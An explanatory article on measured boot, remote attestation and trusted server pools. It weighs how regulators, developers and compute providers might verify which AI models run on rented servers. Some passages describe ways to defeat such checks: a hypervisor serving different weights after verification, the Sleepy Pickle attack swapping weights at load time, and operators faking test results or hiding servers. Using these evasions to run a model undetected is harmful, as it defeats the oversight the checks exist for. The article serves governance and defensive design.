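# Measured-boot trusted pools for restricting which AI models compute providers host

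## What are measured boot and trusted pools?

A trusted pool is a group of servers that have each proved remotely which software they started with. The proof relies on measured boot, in which each stage of a computer's startup records a fingerprint of the next stage before handing over control. Cloud engineers adopted the idea in the early 2010s for customers who worried about tampered servers. It has since interested people who work on AI governance, because many AI models run on machines owned by compute providers, companies that rent out servers and chips, and outsiders have no easy way to check which models those machines run.

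*On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) explains why hardware evidence is attractive. A manufacturer could in theory fuse one model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) into the metal of a chip, so that the chip could run no other model. But models change too often for anyone to build data centres that way. A more practical aim is flexible hardware on which nobody can run forbidden software undetected. Measured boot provides a record that such a scheme could build on, but the record ordinarily ends before any model loads.

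### Hashes, stages and registers

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, which is 256 bits for the widely used SHA-256. The same file always gives the same string, but changing one bit of the file gives an unrelated string. Nobody has found a practical way to build a different file with the same SHA-256 hash as a given file. A measurement is a cryptographic hash of a piece of software or data, taken before the machine uses it. It is useful only when someone compares it with the hash of a copy they have already examined.

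A server starts in a fixed order. According to Gloria Z, code in the processor's read-only memory runs first, followed by the firmware, which initializes the memory and attached devices, and then the bootloader, which finds and loads the operating system's kernel. On a cloud server, the next stage is the hypervisor, a program that divides one physical machine into several virtual machines (VMs). Applications start last. In a measured boot, each stage hashes the next one before starting it.

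Measured boot depends on the order of events. *Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture*, an Internet Engineering Task Force document by Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, describes a machine with a read-only BIOS, a bootloader and a kernel. The BIOS measures the bootloader and stores the result where the bootloader cannot alter it. The bootloader runs only after this, and it then measures the kernel. A tampered bootloader can report a false hash for the kernel, but its own hash was recorded before it ran.

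That record sits in a measurement register, protected storage to which software can add hashes but which it cannot rewrite. In a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a small security chip found in most servers, the name is platform configuration register, or PCR. Intel's newer TDX technology has a counterpart, the RTMR. No program can set such a register to a value of its choice. It can only "extend" it, by this rule:

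new = H(old || H(component))

Here H is the hash function and || means joining two strings end to end. Because the calculation runs only one way, as Arthur and Challener, in *Platform Configuration Registers*, point out, nobody can take a measurement out again. If the register starts at zero, then after the firmware F, the bootloader B and the kernel K it holds

H( H( H(0 || H(F)) || H(B)) || H(K))

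Real values are 64 hexadecimal digits long, so this simplified example uses two-digit numbers. Suppose the firmware's hash is 17, the bootloader's is 42 and the kernel's is 65. Extending the register means joining its old value and the new hash into a four-digit number, dividing by 97 and keeping the remainder. The register starts at 00. The firmware gives 0017, which leaves a remainder of 17. The bootloader then gives 1742, which leaves 93, and the kernel gives 9365, which leaves 53.

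| Start-up | After first stage | After second stage | Final value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firmware 17, bootloader 42, kernel 65 | 17 | 93 | 53 |
| Same, but with a changed bootloader (43) | 17 | 94 | 56 |
| Same three components, kernel recorded before bootloader | 17 | 19 | 02 |

In the second row, the kernel is good, but the final value is still wrong because the register already differed before the kernel was measured. In the third row, every component is good and only the order has changed.

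The toy function has a weakness that real hash functions don't. An intruder who controls the changed bootloader in the second row could report the kernel's hash as 62 instead of 65. Because 9462 also leaves a remainder of 53, the register would end on the approved value. With SHA-256, the intruder would have to search for a number that produces the approved value, and no existing computer could finish that search.

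A legitimate firmware patch changes the final value just as malware does, so whoever keeps the list of good values has to update it with every patch. The register reflects only what some stage hashed. Birkholz and colleagues stress that a TPM collects no measurements itself and depends on other components to supply them. The kernel could also measure an application, as they note, which would add a third set of measurements to the two in their example, but someone has to build that step. Nothing measures the initial read-only code at the bottom of the chain, and engineers call it a root of trust because anyone relying on the chain has to trust the code's manufacturer.

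### Secure boot is a different check

Unlike secure boot, with which it is often confused, measured boot need not block any stage from running. In secure boot, each stage checks a digital signature on the next and doesn't run it if the signature is missing or invalid. A signature is a value that only the holder of a private key can produce, but anyone can check it with the matching public key.

If a server's owner modifies and compiles a kernel, secure boot blocks it unless the owner has been able to add their own signing key. Measured boot lets it start and records an unfamiliar hash. If the server instead runs a vendor's properly signed kernel from two years ago, with a security hole that has since become public, secure boot lets it start unless the vendor has revoked it. Measured boot also lets it start, but anyone checking the record from outside can decide that its hash no longer counts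 as good.

Secure boot alone also gives a remote customer nothing to inspect, because the check happens entirely inside the machine. Measured boot only records the start-up, so even a perfect record of a bad one protects nobody until someone reads it and withholds something from the machine. Operators can use both, and ordinary servers include their secure-boot settings in the measurements.

### From challenge to verdict

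Attestation is how the record reaches someone else. It is a report of measurements, signed by a key rooted in the hardware, and the party or service that checks it is the verifier. A typical exchange goes like this:

1. The verifier sends the server a nonce, a fresh random number that nobody could have predicted.
2. The server's security hardware puts the nonce and the register values into a report and signs it. The signing key stays inside the hardware.
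3. The verifier checks the signature and then follows a chain of certificates from the signing key up to the hardware manufacturer. Without that chain, as Gloria Z observes, all anyone learns is that some key signed the hash.
4. The verifier confirms that the nonce in the report is the one it sent, which rules out a recording of an older answer.
5. The verifier compares the measurements with its reference values, the measurements it accepts as good, and issues a verdict.

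The verdict then goes to whoever has to act on it, by one of two routes that Birkholz and colleagues describe. In the "passport" route, the server gets a signed verdict from the verifier and shows it to others. In the "background check" route, the party that needs the verdict takes the server's raw evidence, sends it to the verifier and waits for the answer. A passport saves work when many parties ask about the same server, but the verdict may be out of date by the time the server shows it.

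The nonce proves that the hardware signed the report after the verifier asked for it, but not that the measurements are equally recent. If a server boots in March and answers a challenge in June, its report has a June signature over March measurements. Birkholz and colleagues state that a nonce cannot distinguish when a value arose from when someone collected it. They add that the machine's state might change immediately after it produces its evidence, so a verifier can only shorten the gap to one it is willing to accept. This matters little for software that doesn't change after start-up, but much more for anything a server loads or replaces later.

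The certificate chain establishes only that a genuine device of a certain make signed the report. Birkholz and colleagues give the example of a company that uses attestation to decide which laptops may join its network. The company wants to admit only the laptops it owns, not every healthy laptop from the same manufacturer, so it needs something specific to each device, such as a list of the laptops' public keys. Similarly, for a pool of servers, proving that a machine has a genuine processor and good software does not prove that it is one of the servers in a particular building.

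A verifier's policy may require a measurement to match a reference value exactly, belong to a set of accepted values, or fall within a range. Whoever writes the policy decides which values are acceptable, and the cryptography guarantees only that the comparison is trustworthy. If the policy accepts a flawed hypervisor, the verifier will pass every server that runs it.

### Confidential VMs

In an ordinary cloud, the hypervisor manages the memory of every virtual machine and can read it, so the provider can too. Measured boot lets customers check that the hypervisor is one they recognize. Newer processors support confidential VMs, which don't require the customer to trust the hypervisor. The processor isolates a confidential VM's memory from the host's operator and can attest the VM's launch state. AMD sells this feature as SEV-SNP and Intel as TDX.

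According to Gloria Z, the processor encrypts the VM's data before it leaves for the memory chips, using a key held in hardware registers that no software can read. The hypervisor still allocates memory, disks and devices, but it can see only ciphertext and which addresses the VM accesses. The processor also measures what it loads at launch, so a customer can confirm that the provider started the customer's own software image unaltered. Google Cloud, Azure and Tencent all offer these confidential VMs. Large AI models also need graphics processors. Nvidia's H100 has a confidential mode with its own chip identity and attestation, which a confidential VM can bundle with the main processor's report.

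The protection stops at the edge of the VM. Gloria Z gives the example of a user who runs a personal AI agent in an isolated environment on Amazon's cloud and uses attestation to verify that it is exactly the intended image. The agent uses Anthropic's Claude as its model and is written to send it prompts over the network, so the user's prompts reach Anthropic even though the attestation is valid and the encryption holds.

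For a pool, the more important difference is what an attestation covers. A TPM report covers the physical server's start-up, while a confidential VM's report covers one virtual machine and the hardware and firmware beneath it. The VM's report doesn't cover other VMs on the same server, which could be running anything.

### The OpenStack pools

OpenStack is open-source software for running a cloud. Its compute component, Nova, has a scheduler that picks a physical host for each new virtual machine. Attendees at the April 2011 Design Summit discussed a plan to make the scheduler check hosts before picking one. *Trusted computing pool for openstack*, a message Fred sent to the project's mailing list, describes how this would work.

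The plan relied on Intel's Trusted Execution Technology (TXT), which hashes the hypervisor during start-up and stores the hash in TPM registers. A separate attestation server, hosted by the cloud provider, would challenge each host while it was running, read the registers and compare them with a database of good hashes that an administrator had entered beforehand. When a customer asked for a trusted host, a new filter in the scheduler would query the attestation server and remove every host that failed from the list of candidates. Fred expected providers to sell this as a premium service.

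The provider thus ran the hosts, the scheduler and the verifier, and its administrator chose the reference values. This arrangement suits a customer who fears that an intruder has installed malicious code beneath the hypervisor, but it offers little protection against a provider that ignores its own scheduler.

The filter entered Nova in May 2012. An Intel brief with a 2014 copyright date describes using TXT for the launch, a program called OpenAttestation to verify servers and assemble the pool, and the OpenStack scheduler to place workloads in it. The brief also describes a local check, in which an administrator stores the expected launch measurement in the TPM during set-up and the boot process compares each later launch with it. Intel planned to add geographic tags next, so that a customer could keep virtual machines and their storage in a chosen location.

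Few people seem to have used any of this in OpenStack itself. In May 2017, Perez (*Anyone using the scheduler trusted filter?*, 2017) asked whether any cloud operators used the filter, noting that after five years it was still experimental and no third-party test showed that it worked. The same month, OpenStack's *Deprecate scheduler trusted filter* marked it as incomplete and untested in the Pike release (version 16.0.0), with no replacement planned. OpenStack removed it in the next release, Queens (17.0.0), because it had always been experimental, had no continuous testing and had "no reported users" (zhangyangyang and Riedemann, *Remove deprecated TrustedFilter*, 2017). OpenStack's *Remove OS::Compute::Trust metadef*, a later clean-up of leftover settings, confirms the release in which the filter was removed.

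OpenStack dropped one piece of scheduling code that nobody maintained, which is not evidence against measured boot itself. But because its pools had "no reported users", they left behind a design and very little operating experience. A scheme for AI models therefore cannot cite them as a track record.

### What the original pool decided

The trusted-pools procedure in OpenStack's *Security hardening* measures a compute node's BIOS, hypervisor and operating system. It does not measure customers' virtual machines or the software running inside them, so it covers less than the document's claim that a provider "can ensure that the compute node runs only software with verified measurements".

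The filter's code is more exact about what the pool did, and Riedemann preserved it in the change that deleted it. Each virtual machine in OpenStack has a "flavor", a preset that fixes its size and other properties. The filter looked in the flavor for a property named trust:trusted_host and compared its value with the level that the attestation server had returned for the host. The outcomes were these:

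| Mark on the workload | Host attested as trusted | Host attested as untrusted | Host's state unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| "trusted" | accepted | rejected | rejected |
| "untrusted" | rejected | accepted | rejected |
| no mark | accepted | accepted | accepted |

For an unmarked workload (bottom row), the function returned "true" for any host, and one of the accompanying tests confirms that it did so without contacting the attestation server. The function rejected a verified host only in the middle row, where the workload was marked for an untrusted one.

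This default could also leave customers who wanted protection without it. The documentation told administrators to mark a flavor with the property trusted_host, but the code checked for that name with a prefix. A flavor marked as instructed therefore appears to have counted as unmarked, so its virtual machines could have landed on any host. Some other part of the system may have corrected for this, but the filter did not, and because the feature had so few users, the mismatch might well have gone unfixed for years.

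The timing of the check also weakened it slightly. By default, the scheduler reused each result for 60 seconds, because a new query for every decision would have slowed it badly. The filter ran only when the scheduler was choosing a host, so if an administrator later restarted that host with a different hypervisor, the filter would not have moved the virtual machines already assigned to it.

The pool identified which hosts were fit to receive a customer's sensitive workload. It had no list of permitted workloads and could not have enforced one, because the measurements stopped at the operating system and the filter checked them only for workloads marked as requiring a trusted host. A user could therefore run an unapproved program on a fully verified server by leaving the mark off.

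## Who would restrict model hosting, and what would a provider have to prove?

Enforcing a limit on model hosting requires checking whether a workload should be on a server at all, whereas the OpenStack pool checked whether the server could be trusted with the workload. At least four parties might want this check. They suspect different people, so evidence that satisfies one may be worthless to another.

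### Four parties and whom they distrust

A developer that runs its model on rented servers usually wants to keep the weights secret from the provider's staff, intruders in the provider's network and other customers on the same machines. Unlike the other three parties that might restrict hosting, the developer has direct control, because nobody can run the model without the weights. It can send them encrypted and rely on key release, which means handing over the decryption key only after a server passes attestation. It has no interest in which other models the provider hosts. Publishing the weights ends this control, as Khawam (2026) points out in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

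A provider enforcing its own policy can't assume its customers will follow it. Suppose its terms of service forbid models whose safety training has been removed. The provider owns the servers and knows how many it has, but a customer who rents a whole server chooses the software on it. If the customer uses a confidential VM, the provider can't read the VM's memory to identify the model.

A regulator with an approved list (the models that a provider may host) has to distrust the provider as well, because the provider earns money from each customer it accepts and may have developed the model itself. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of ways to govern models in use, treats the company running a model as a possible adversary that could lie about which model it is running or subvert the attestation. The regulator could instead send test questions to the public service and judge the model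 by its answers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that this approach misses models that a company uses privately, and that a dishonest operator might recognize the tests and fake the results, although recognizing them could be difficult.

States that have signed an agreement distrust each other's governments too. A government could order a provider to hide a model and then vouch for the provider's records. Ansari assessed twenty mechanisms for overseeing models in use and rated none adequate against a highly capable state that runs the model itself. This is one author's judgement, but an international agreement would have to assume such an adversary.

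### The case for using compute providers

Heim, Fist and colleagues (2024), in *Governing Through the Cloud*, argue that governments should use compute providers as intermediaries in AI regulation, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. The most capable models need large data centres, which few companies own. Each of those companies typically serves several AI firms and can cut any of them off. Heim and colleagues describe four roles:

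- As securers, providers protect buildings, networks and hardware, which helps to prevent the theft of weights.
- As record keepers, they retain information that they mostly collect already for billing, such as which chips a customer used and for how long.
- As verifiers, they check a customer's identity and whether the work on the servers matches what the customer declared.
- As enforcers, they withhold computing power. They could refuse to deploy an unlicensed model, or shut down one that spreads like a computer worm.

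The last role could extend to software that automatically blocks unapproved models. It could also support a provider's own rules, since a provider can put conditions on AI in its terms of service without waiting for a law.

Heim and colleagues rated these powers separately for feasibility. Providers already close accounts routinely. They could probably also tell large-scale training from large-scale inference (running a finished model to answer requests) by looking at chip use and network traffic. But in 2024 they could not act against a particular model without seeing the customer's code or data. They inspect these only with permission, or when they must to keep the cluster healthy or obey the law. A provider might therefore know that a customer is running inference on 64 chips without knowing whether the model is approved.

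Heim and colleagues hoped that confidential computing, the technology behind confidential VMs, would close this gap by letting a customer prove one fact about a workload without revealing the rest. They noted that nobody had yet fully validated such techniques in production. Their legal example is also out of date because it relies on Executive Order 14110, which a later order revoked in January 2025 (Ansari 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*).

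### Where customers could go instead

A customer refused by one provider can try another. Heim and colleagues accept that a country acting alone may drive customers and providers abroad, and that the riskiest projects would go wherever scrutiny is weakest. They discuss one remedy, a club of countries that would give access to advanced chips only to countries that adopt the same oversight. They warn that this could damage the American chip industry and would work only while the members kept their lead in chips.

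They are less worried about customers who split a job among several providers to stay under a reporting threshold. A new generation of models typically needs about ten times as much training compute as the last. If the threshold sits just above today's models, a developer would need more than ten large providers to hide a training run, and few providers are large enough. This argument doesn't apply to hosting. Each copy of a finished model can answer requests on its own, so a customer could rent a few servers from each of ten providers without connecting them. The objection that customers will go to other providers is therefore stronger against a limit on hosting than against a limit on training.

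Users can also avoid providers' restrictions by running models on privately owned hardware. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that providers' records do not cover machines that companies keep on their own premises. Heim and colleagues want the rules to apply to large companies that supply computing power only to themselves, but they concede that such a company has an unusually strong incentive to file false reports. They suggest whistleblower schemes and direct inspections. Neither would do much about someone who downloads published weights and runs them on a home computer, since no provider is in a position to refuse to host the model.

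These objections matter more to a regulator that wants nobody to run a model than to a provider that only wants to keep it off its own servers. If a customer who is refused moves to a competitor, the provider has still achieved its aim, but the regulator has achieved much less.

### Presence, exclusion and coverage

The evidence could support three claims. Suppose a provider has 1,000 servers with eight AI chips each, and the approved list contains one model, M. Suppose also that engineers have extended the measurements to include model weights, which ordinary measured boot leaves out.

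A presence claim is the claim that a named model is running on a particular machine. For example, a provider might show an attestation that model M is running on server 12, where it uses four of the eight chips. The attestation can be true even if an unapproved model is running on the other four chips in a separate virtual machine.

An exclusion claim is the claim that only approved models can run on a given machine. To support it, the attested software on server 12 would have to control all eight chips and refuse any weights that are not on the list. A log showing that the server has only ever run M would not be enough, because an operator could load another model later. Exclusion also does not imply presence, because an idle server with the right software satisfies the exclusion claim without running M.

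A coverage claim is that every relevant machine the provider has is under an exclusion claim. Suppose the provider produces valid exclusion evidence for 990 servers and never mentions the other ten. Those ten could be running an unapproved model, and the 990 attestations would look the same because they contain no information about machines that didn't answer a challenge. The verifier therefore needs a count of the machines from another source, such as purchase records or an inspection.

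| Party | Claim it needs | What could go wrong with less |
|---|---|---|
| Developer protecting its weights | Presence, on each server that receives the key | The weights reach a server whose software lets staff copy them |
| Provider enforcing its own policy | Exclusion, on each server that the policy covers | A customer runs a forbidden model beside a permitted one |
| Regulator with an approved list | Coverage, for each provider it regulates | The provider puts unapproved models on servers it does not report |
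| States checking an agreement | Coverage for every relevant provider, and a search for secret data centres | A government hides a whole provider or site |

The developer needs slightly more than the presence claim that M is running on server 12. The attestation must also identify the surrounding software, and the developer must have checked that this software prevents the weights from leaking. The provider doesn't need a coverage proof for itself because it can consult its own inventory, but it would need one to convince a regulator that it enforces its policy everywhere.

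Baker and colleagues divide how an AI agreement would be checked into steps that roughly correspond to these claims. Inspectors would confirm that computing power was used as declared, which is close to presence. They would then look for undeclared uses of known data centres, which is close to exclusion, and for hidden data centres, which is part of coverage. Another step is to check whether the declared models have the required properties, such as acceptable results on a safety test. In a trusted pool, whoever compiles the approved list would have to check this beforehand.

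The correspondence is loose because Baker and colleagues mainly consider work that uses thousands of high-end chips for several months, whereas an exclusion claim can concern one server. They acknowledge that a frontier model may be dangerous even when deployed on a smaller scale. Their reasoning about cheating still applies to a pool. A rational cheat picks the step where detection is least likely, so the arrangement is about as reliable as its weakest step. While ten servers remain uncounted, better evidence about server 12 helps the regulator very little.

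### Rules in force and proposals in late 2026

As of late 2026, no rule in force in China, the European Union or the United States appears to require a compute provider to prove by attestation which models its servers run. Some rules restrict models or customers, but they rely on registration, reporting and customer identity checks.

China comes closest to having an official list of approved models. Under its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company must undergo a security assessment and file its algorithm with the authorities before it offers the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilize people. The duty falls on the company offering the service, and the measures do not require hardware attestation. A regulator could build an approved list from such a register, but it would have to add hashes or signatures that a server could check.

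The EU's AI Act places extra duties on developers of models trained with more than 10^25 operations. Ansari's *Beyond Training* compares this threshold with its American and British counterparts and finds that none attaches a duty to inference. Even for training, regulators in all three places depend on figures that developers report themselves. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, none of these regulators has an independent technical way to check the figures.

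The US AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have required licences to export the weights of the most compute-intensive unpublished models, but the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that May that it would not enforce the rule. Legal 500's *Commerce Targets Remote Access To Advanced Chips* (2026) reports that BIS rescinded it in a new rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. The new rule is the most direct American restriction on rented computing power. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS had previously advised that renting out capacity fell outside the export rules because the provider ships nothing to the user.

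The licence requirement depends on who the customer is. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows its chips are going to a data centre that will provide more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries. That is roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips, far more than one copy of a model normally needs. The rule also covers intermediaries that train or provide models for those companies. Suppliers have to investigate the data centre's customers, and if the data centre withholds the information, BIS presumes the supplier knows of a prohibited use. An American company running a Chinese model for its own purposes does not trigger the requirement.

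The US government has restricted Chinese-developed models only in some settings. The Department of Homeland Security has excluded the technology of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, from federal civilian agencies' systems. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that in November 2026 two House committee chairmen urged a wider ban, covering Chinese-developed models in federal systems and high-risk critical infrastructure. The administration was considering a milder measure that would have companies disclose on their websites that they use Chinese models. The Straits Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* reports that Airbnb uses Alibaba's Qwen for customer service and that the coding tool Cursor has its own model, Composer 2, built on a version of Moonshot AI's Kimi. A disclosure policy would have to handle both cases,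 and whether Composer 2 counts as Chinese depends on when a modified model becomes a new one.

Hash checking is also a poor way to enforce a ban on named developers. A DeepSeek file with a single changed weight would no longer match a list of forbidden hashes. A list of approved hashes would block the altered file, but it would also block every harmless modification that nobody had submitted for approval.

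Other American proposals concern customers and chips. The Cloud Security Act, introduced in June 2026, would let cloud providers voluntarily tell the Commerce Department about suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to *US Cloud Bill Targets China AI Loophole* (IANS, 2026). *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes a revised AI OVERWATCH Act, which would permanently bar China from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely. It also reports that Nvidia will require some overseas cloud providers to verify where its chips are. A provider could pass that location check regardless of which models it hosts.

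An approved list in the United States might also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, argues that any system for licensing model weights should include First Amendment protections, whether or not courts come to treat weights as speech.

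## How do a model's weights get into the measurement?

A verifier can know exactly which firmware and kernel a server started with without knowing anything about the model on it. The weights are usually on a separate disk, and the software that runs the model and answers requests reads them only after start-up has finished. The processor therefore does not measure them, according to *Backend infrastructure*, documentation from Tinfoil, a company that serves AI models from confidential VMs.

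The separate attestation report from a graphics processor (GPU), such as Nvidia's H100, doesn't identify the weights either. A verifier can learn from it that the GPU is genuine, which firmware it runs and whether its confidential mode is on. The weights are loaded into the GPU's memory later, as ordinary data, so the report looks the same whether the model is approved or banned.

Tinfoil joins the two kinds of evidence during start-up. The main processor measures a program inside the confidential VM, and that program then checks the attestation of each Nvidia GPU and aborts the start-up if a check fails. A customer who verifies the processor's report therefore also knows that the GPUs passed, without contacting them separately.

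The measurement still doesn't cover the weights at that point. NVIDIA's *Appendix C. Component Responsibilities and Interfaces*, part of a reference design for confidential inference, lists the attestation evidence as claims about the processor, the GPU, the VM's image and its launch configuration. The model's hash and signature appear in a separate entry, for the interface through which the VM fetches its files. Engineers can connect the weights to the attestation evidence by putting them on a disk whose hash is part of the start-up measurement, by having a measured program hash them and record the result, or by having a measured program accept only weights with a valid signature.

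### A disk that returns only the measured weights

Tinfoil (2026) describes a tool called Modelwrap that takes the disk route. It works like this:

1. Someone picks an exact version of a model on Hugging Face, a website where developers publish weights. Modelwrap downloads the files, compares them with the site's checksums and arranges them in a standard layout.
2. Modelwrap packs the files into a read-only disk image, cuts the image into 4 KB blocks and hashes each block. It then hashes the hashes, level by level, until only one 32-byte value remains, the root hash.
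3. The root hash goes into a configuration file. The hash of that file goes into the kernel command line, a short list of settings that the kernel receives as it starts. The processor includes the command line in its launch measurement.
4. During start-up, the VM checks the configuration file against the hash on the command line and then attaches the disk image.
5. Each time the serving program reads a block from the disk, a part of the Linux kernel called dm-verity hashes the block and checks it against the tree. If the block is wrong, the program gets an error instead of the data.

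Changing a single weight changes the root hash, then the configuration file's hash, then the command line and finally the attestation. If someone alters the disk without changing the root hash, the attestation still matches, but the altered blocks won't load. Android phones have protected their system software in the same way since 2013. The serving program doesn't need to be modified because the checking happens beneath it. One VM image can serve many models, each on its own disk.

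Tinfoil's *modelwrap* (2026) is open-source, so anyone can download the same version of a published model, repeat the steps and compare root hashes. If the weights are secret, outsiders can only confirm that the root hash hasn't changed. Someone compiling an approved list would therefore need access to the weights or a trusted tester who had access. Otherwise, nobody independent would have connected the listed hash to a tested model.

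### Hashing 140 GB

A model with 70 billion parameters, each stored in 16 bits (two bytes), takes up 140 GB. Tinfoil reports that Modelwrap took 4 minutes 5 seconds to build the image of a 183 GB model, or about 0.75 GB per second, and 13 minutes 25 seconds for a 554 GB model, which is slightly slower per gigabyte. At those rates, the 140 GB model would take about 3 minutes 7 seconds or 3 minutes 23 seconds, respectively. Both estimates include writing the disk image, so hashing alone should be quicker on the same machine. The operator builds the image once for each version of a model.

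A single hash over the whole file would be awkward to use at loading time, because the loader can't confirm any of the file until it has read all 140 GB. The tree spreads the work out. Since each hash is 32 bytes, one 4 KB block holds 128 of them:

| Level | What the blocks contain | Number of blocks |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The weights | 34,179,688 |
| 1 | Hashes of the data blocks | 267,029 |
| 2 | Hashes of the level 1 blocks | 2,087 |
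| 3 | Hashes of the level 2 blocks | 17 |
| 4 | Hashes of the level 3 blocks | 1 |

The root hash is the hash of the only block at level 4. To check a block of weights from scratch, the kernel computes five hashes, one for the block and one at each level above it. It can keep the upper blocks in memory once it has checked them, so most reads need only one new hash. The four levels of hashes take up about 1.1 GB of disk space, or 0.8% of the model's size, which is the percentage Tinfoil measured.

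Checking the weights against the tree slows loading. Tinfoil found that loading a model from a fast disk, with nothing already in memory, took about 80% longer with verification. It expects a newer Linux version to speed up these reads by roughly 35%. Once the weights are in the GPU's memory, the model answers requests at full speed, because dm-verity checks only data read from the disk.

### A loader that records what it loads

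An operator can have a measured program hash the weights as it loads them, instead of fixing them before the machine starts. The program adds the hash to a measurement register, and the next attestation includes the new value. This extends measured boot by one stage, so if the loader were altered to report a false hash, its own measurement would reveal the change, as it does for a tampered bootloader.

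Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, tried a small version of this by simulating a measured boot on a software-emulated TPM, with one register for the model. His verifier accepted the signed report when the register held the expected value and the report matched a fresh challenge. When he put a different model hash into the register, the signature was still valid but the verifier flagged the mismatch. It also rejected an old report replayed against a new challenge.

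The experiment shows that the protocol works, but not that it's secure on real hardware. Sokolov used a made-up hash instead of hashing a model, and he used a software TPM, which has none of the physical protection of a real one. He calls measuring the model itself an engineering commitment that not all deployments make today.

The hardware determines what a loader can record. Intel TDX gives each confidential VM four registers that software inside the VM can extend while it runs. AMD SEV-SNP fixes its launch measurement when the VM starts and has no such registers of its own. On both, software can also request a report and supply 64 bytes of its choice, called the report data, which the processor signs along with the measurements. Linux can automatically extend one of a TPM's registers through its Integrity Measurement Architecture (IMA), a kernel feature that hashes files when programs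 open them and keeps a list of the hashes.

| Technology | What software can record after launch | What a verifier has to watch for |
|---|---|---|
| Intel TDX | Hashes added to a register, or 64 bytes of report data | Whether the measured loader extends the register before it uses the weights |
| AMD SEV-SNP | 64 bytes of report data; registers only if engineers add a virtual TPM | Whether any other program in the VM can request a report with different data |
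| TPM with Linux IMA | A hash for each file that IMA's rules cover | Whether the rules cover the weight files, and whether the list matches the register |

Report data is weaker evidence than a register because the software chooses it separately for each report. A program could put model A's hash in one report and model B's in the next, and neither report would contain any trace of the other model. A register's final value would reflect both hashes, but the verifier would need the list of loaded files to interpret it.

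The report data normally also carries the verifier's nonce and often the key for the encrypted connection. A loader can fit everything in by submitting a single hash of all the items, as long as the verifier knows how they were combined.

IMA's usual rules mainly cover programs and files that the administrator account opens, so a serving program running under an ordinary account might read 140 GB of weights without leaving an entry in IMA's log. To record the weights, an administrator has to write a rule for those files. IMA running on the physical server also can't measure files read inside a confidential VM.

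### Signatures, and files that change after the check

Both methods so far give the verifier a hash for a particular model, while a signed manifest gives it the signer's identity. The manifest lists the model's files and their hashes, and the developer or an approving body signs it. A loader inside the measured VM holds the signer's public key. It checks the signature, hashes the files and compares the hashes with those in the manifest. Sigstore, an open-source project for signing software, offers a tool for signing models called Model Transparency.

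Signing suits a pool that hosts many models, because the signer can approve another one without changing the VM's reference values. But the attestation then covers only the loader and the key, so the verifier learns that the VM accepts models from a certain signer but not which model it loaded. An old model that the signer no longer approves of will also pass until someone revokes it. The loader can show which model it loaded by also adding the manifest's hash to a register.

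Tinfoil considered signing the weights but rejected it as insufficient, because the files can change between the check and their use. Suppose a loader in a confidential VM reads all 140 GB, confirms the signature and reports success. The serving program then reads the same files again to load them. The processor protects the VM's memory, but the provider's hypervisor still supplies the virtual disk, so it could return the approved weights on the first read and different ones on the second. The VM would then run the wrong model even though the loader had correctly verified a genuine signature.

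A loader that hashes the files and extends a register has the same weakness if it reads them once to hash them and again to load them. Checking every read, as dm-verity does, fixes this. The loader could instead copy the weights into the VM's protected memory, hash the copy and load the model only from there, which takes at least 140 GB of spare memory. It could also hash the data as it passes to the GPU and refuse all requests until the final hash matches.

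Checking every read still fails if the approved file contains code that changes the weights. Trail of Bits' *PCC* (2024), a security company's review of Apple's design, mentions Sleepy Pickle, an attack developed by the company's staff that replaces a model's weights as the model loads. The attack is named after pickle, a common Python file format that can contain instructions as well as numbers. If an approving body hashed such a file without inspecting it, the file on disk would always match its hash, but the weights in memory would differ from those in the file. An approved list should therefore admit only formats that hold numbers but not instructions, such as safetensors.

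### One model, many hashes

A file hash identifies an exact sequence of bytes, but the same model can be stored as many different sequences. An operator might store the 140 GB of weights as one file, split them into 28 files of 5 GB (sharding), or convert them from safetensors to the format that a different serving program expects. The weights are the same numbers in each case, but the file hashes and Modelwrap's root hash all change.

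Quantization changes the weights themselves by storing each one in fewer bits, so the 140 GB model shrinks to 70 GB at 8 bits or 35 GB at 4 bits. The resulting derived model may answer some questions differently. Customers have reason to care because a provider can save money by quietly serving a smaller version. Tinfoil lists silent quantization among the problems that Modelwrap is meant to expose.

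A hash can be designed to depend only on a model's weights and not on how they are packaged. Gloria Z warns that a careless design can give two significantly different models the same hash, even if the hash function itself is sound. Suppose the scheme reads the numbers in each table of weights row by row but leaves out the table's shape. A table with the rows 1 2 3 and 4 5 6 then gives the same sequence as one with the rows 1 2, 3 4 and 5 6. Similarly, a scheme that ignores the order of a model's layers would give the same hash if the layers were rearranged. A sound scheme has to include each table's name, position, shape and number format.

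Gloria Z also warns against hashing too early in the loading process. Some serving programs can quantize a model while loading it. If the loader hashes the 16-bit files and the serving program then converts them to 4 bits, the recorded hash won't identify the model that actually answers requests, even though it matches the files. The verifier would also need to know the setting that controls the conversion.

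### What else has to be measured

That setting is one of many things outside the weights that affect what a model does. The tokenizer converts text into the numbers the model works with, so a different tokenizer can make a model with approved weights behave strangely. The system prompt, a standing instruction the operator places before each user's request, can completely change the model's answers.

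*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) considers a public agency that uses a model to help score research proposals and wants to keep the scoring rubric secret so that applicants can't tailor their proposals to it. An applicant who appeals needs to know that the agency used the declared model with the declared rubric. Measuring the weights alone wouldn't show this, because the same model would produce different scores with a different rubric.

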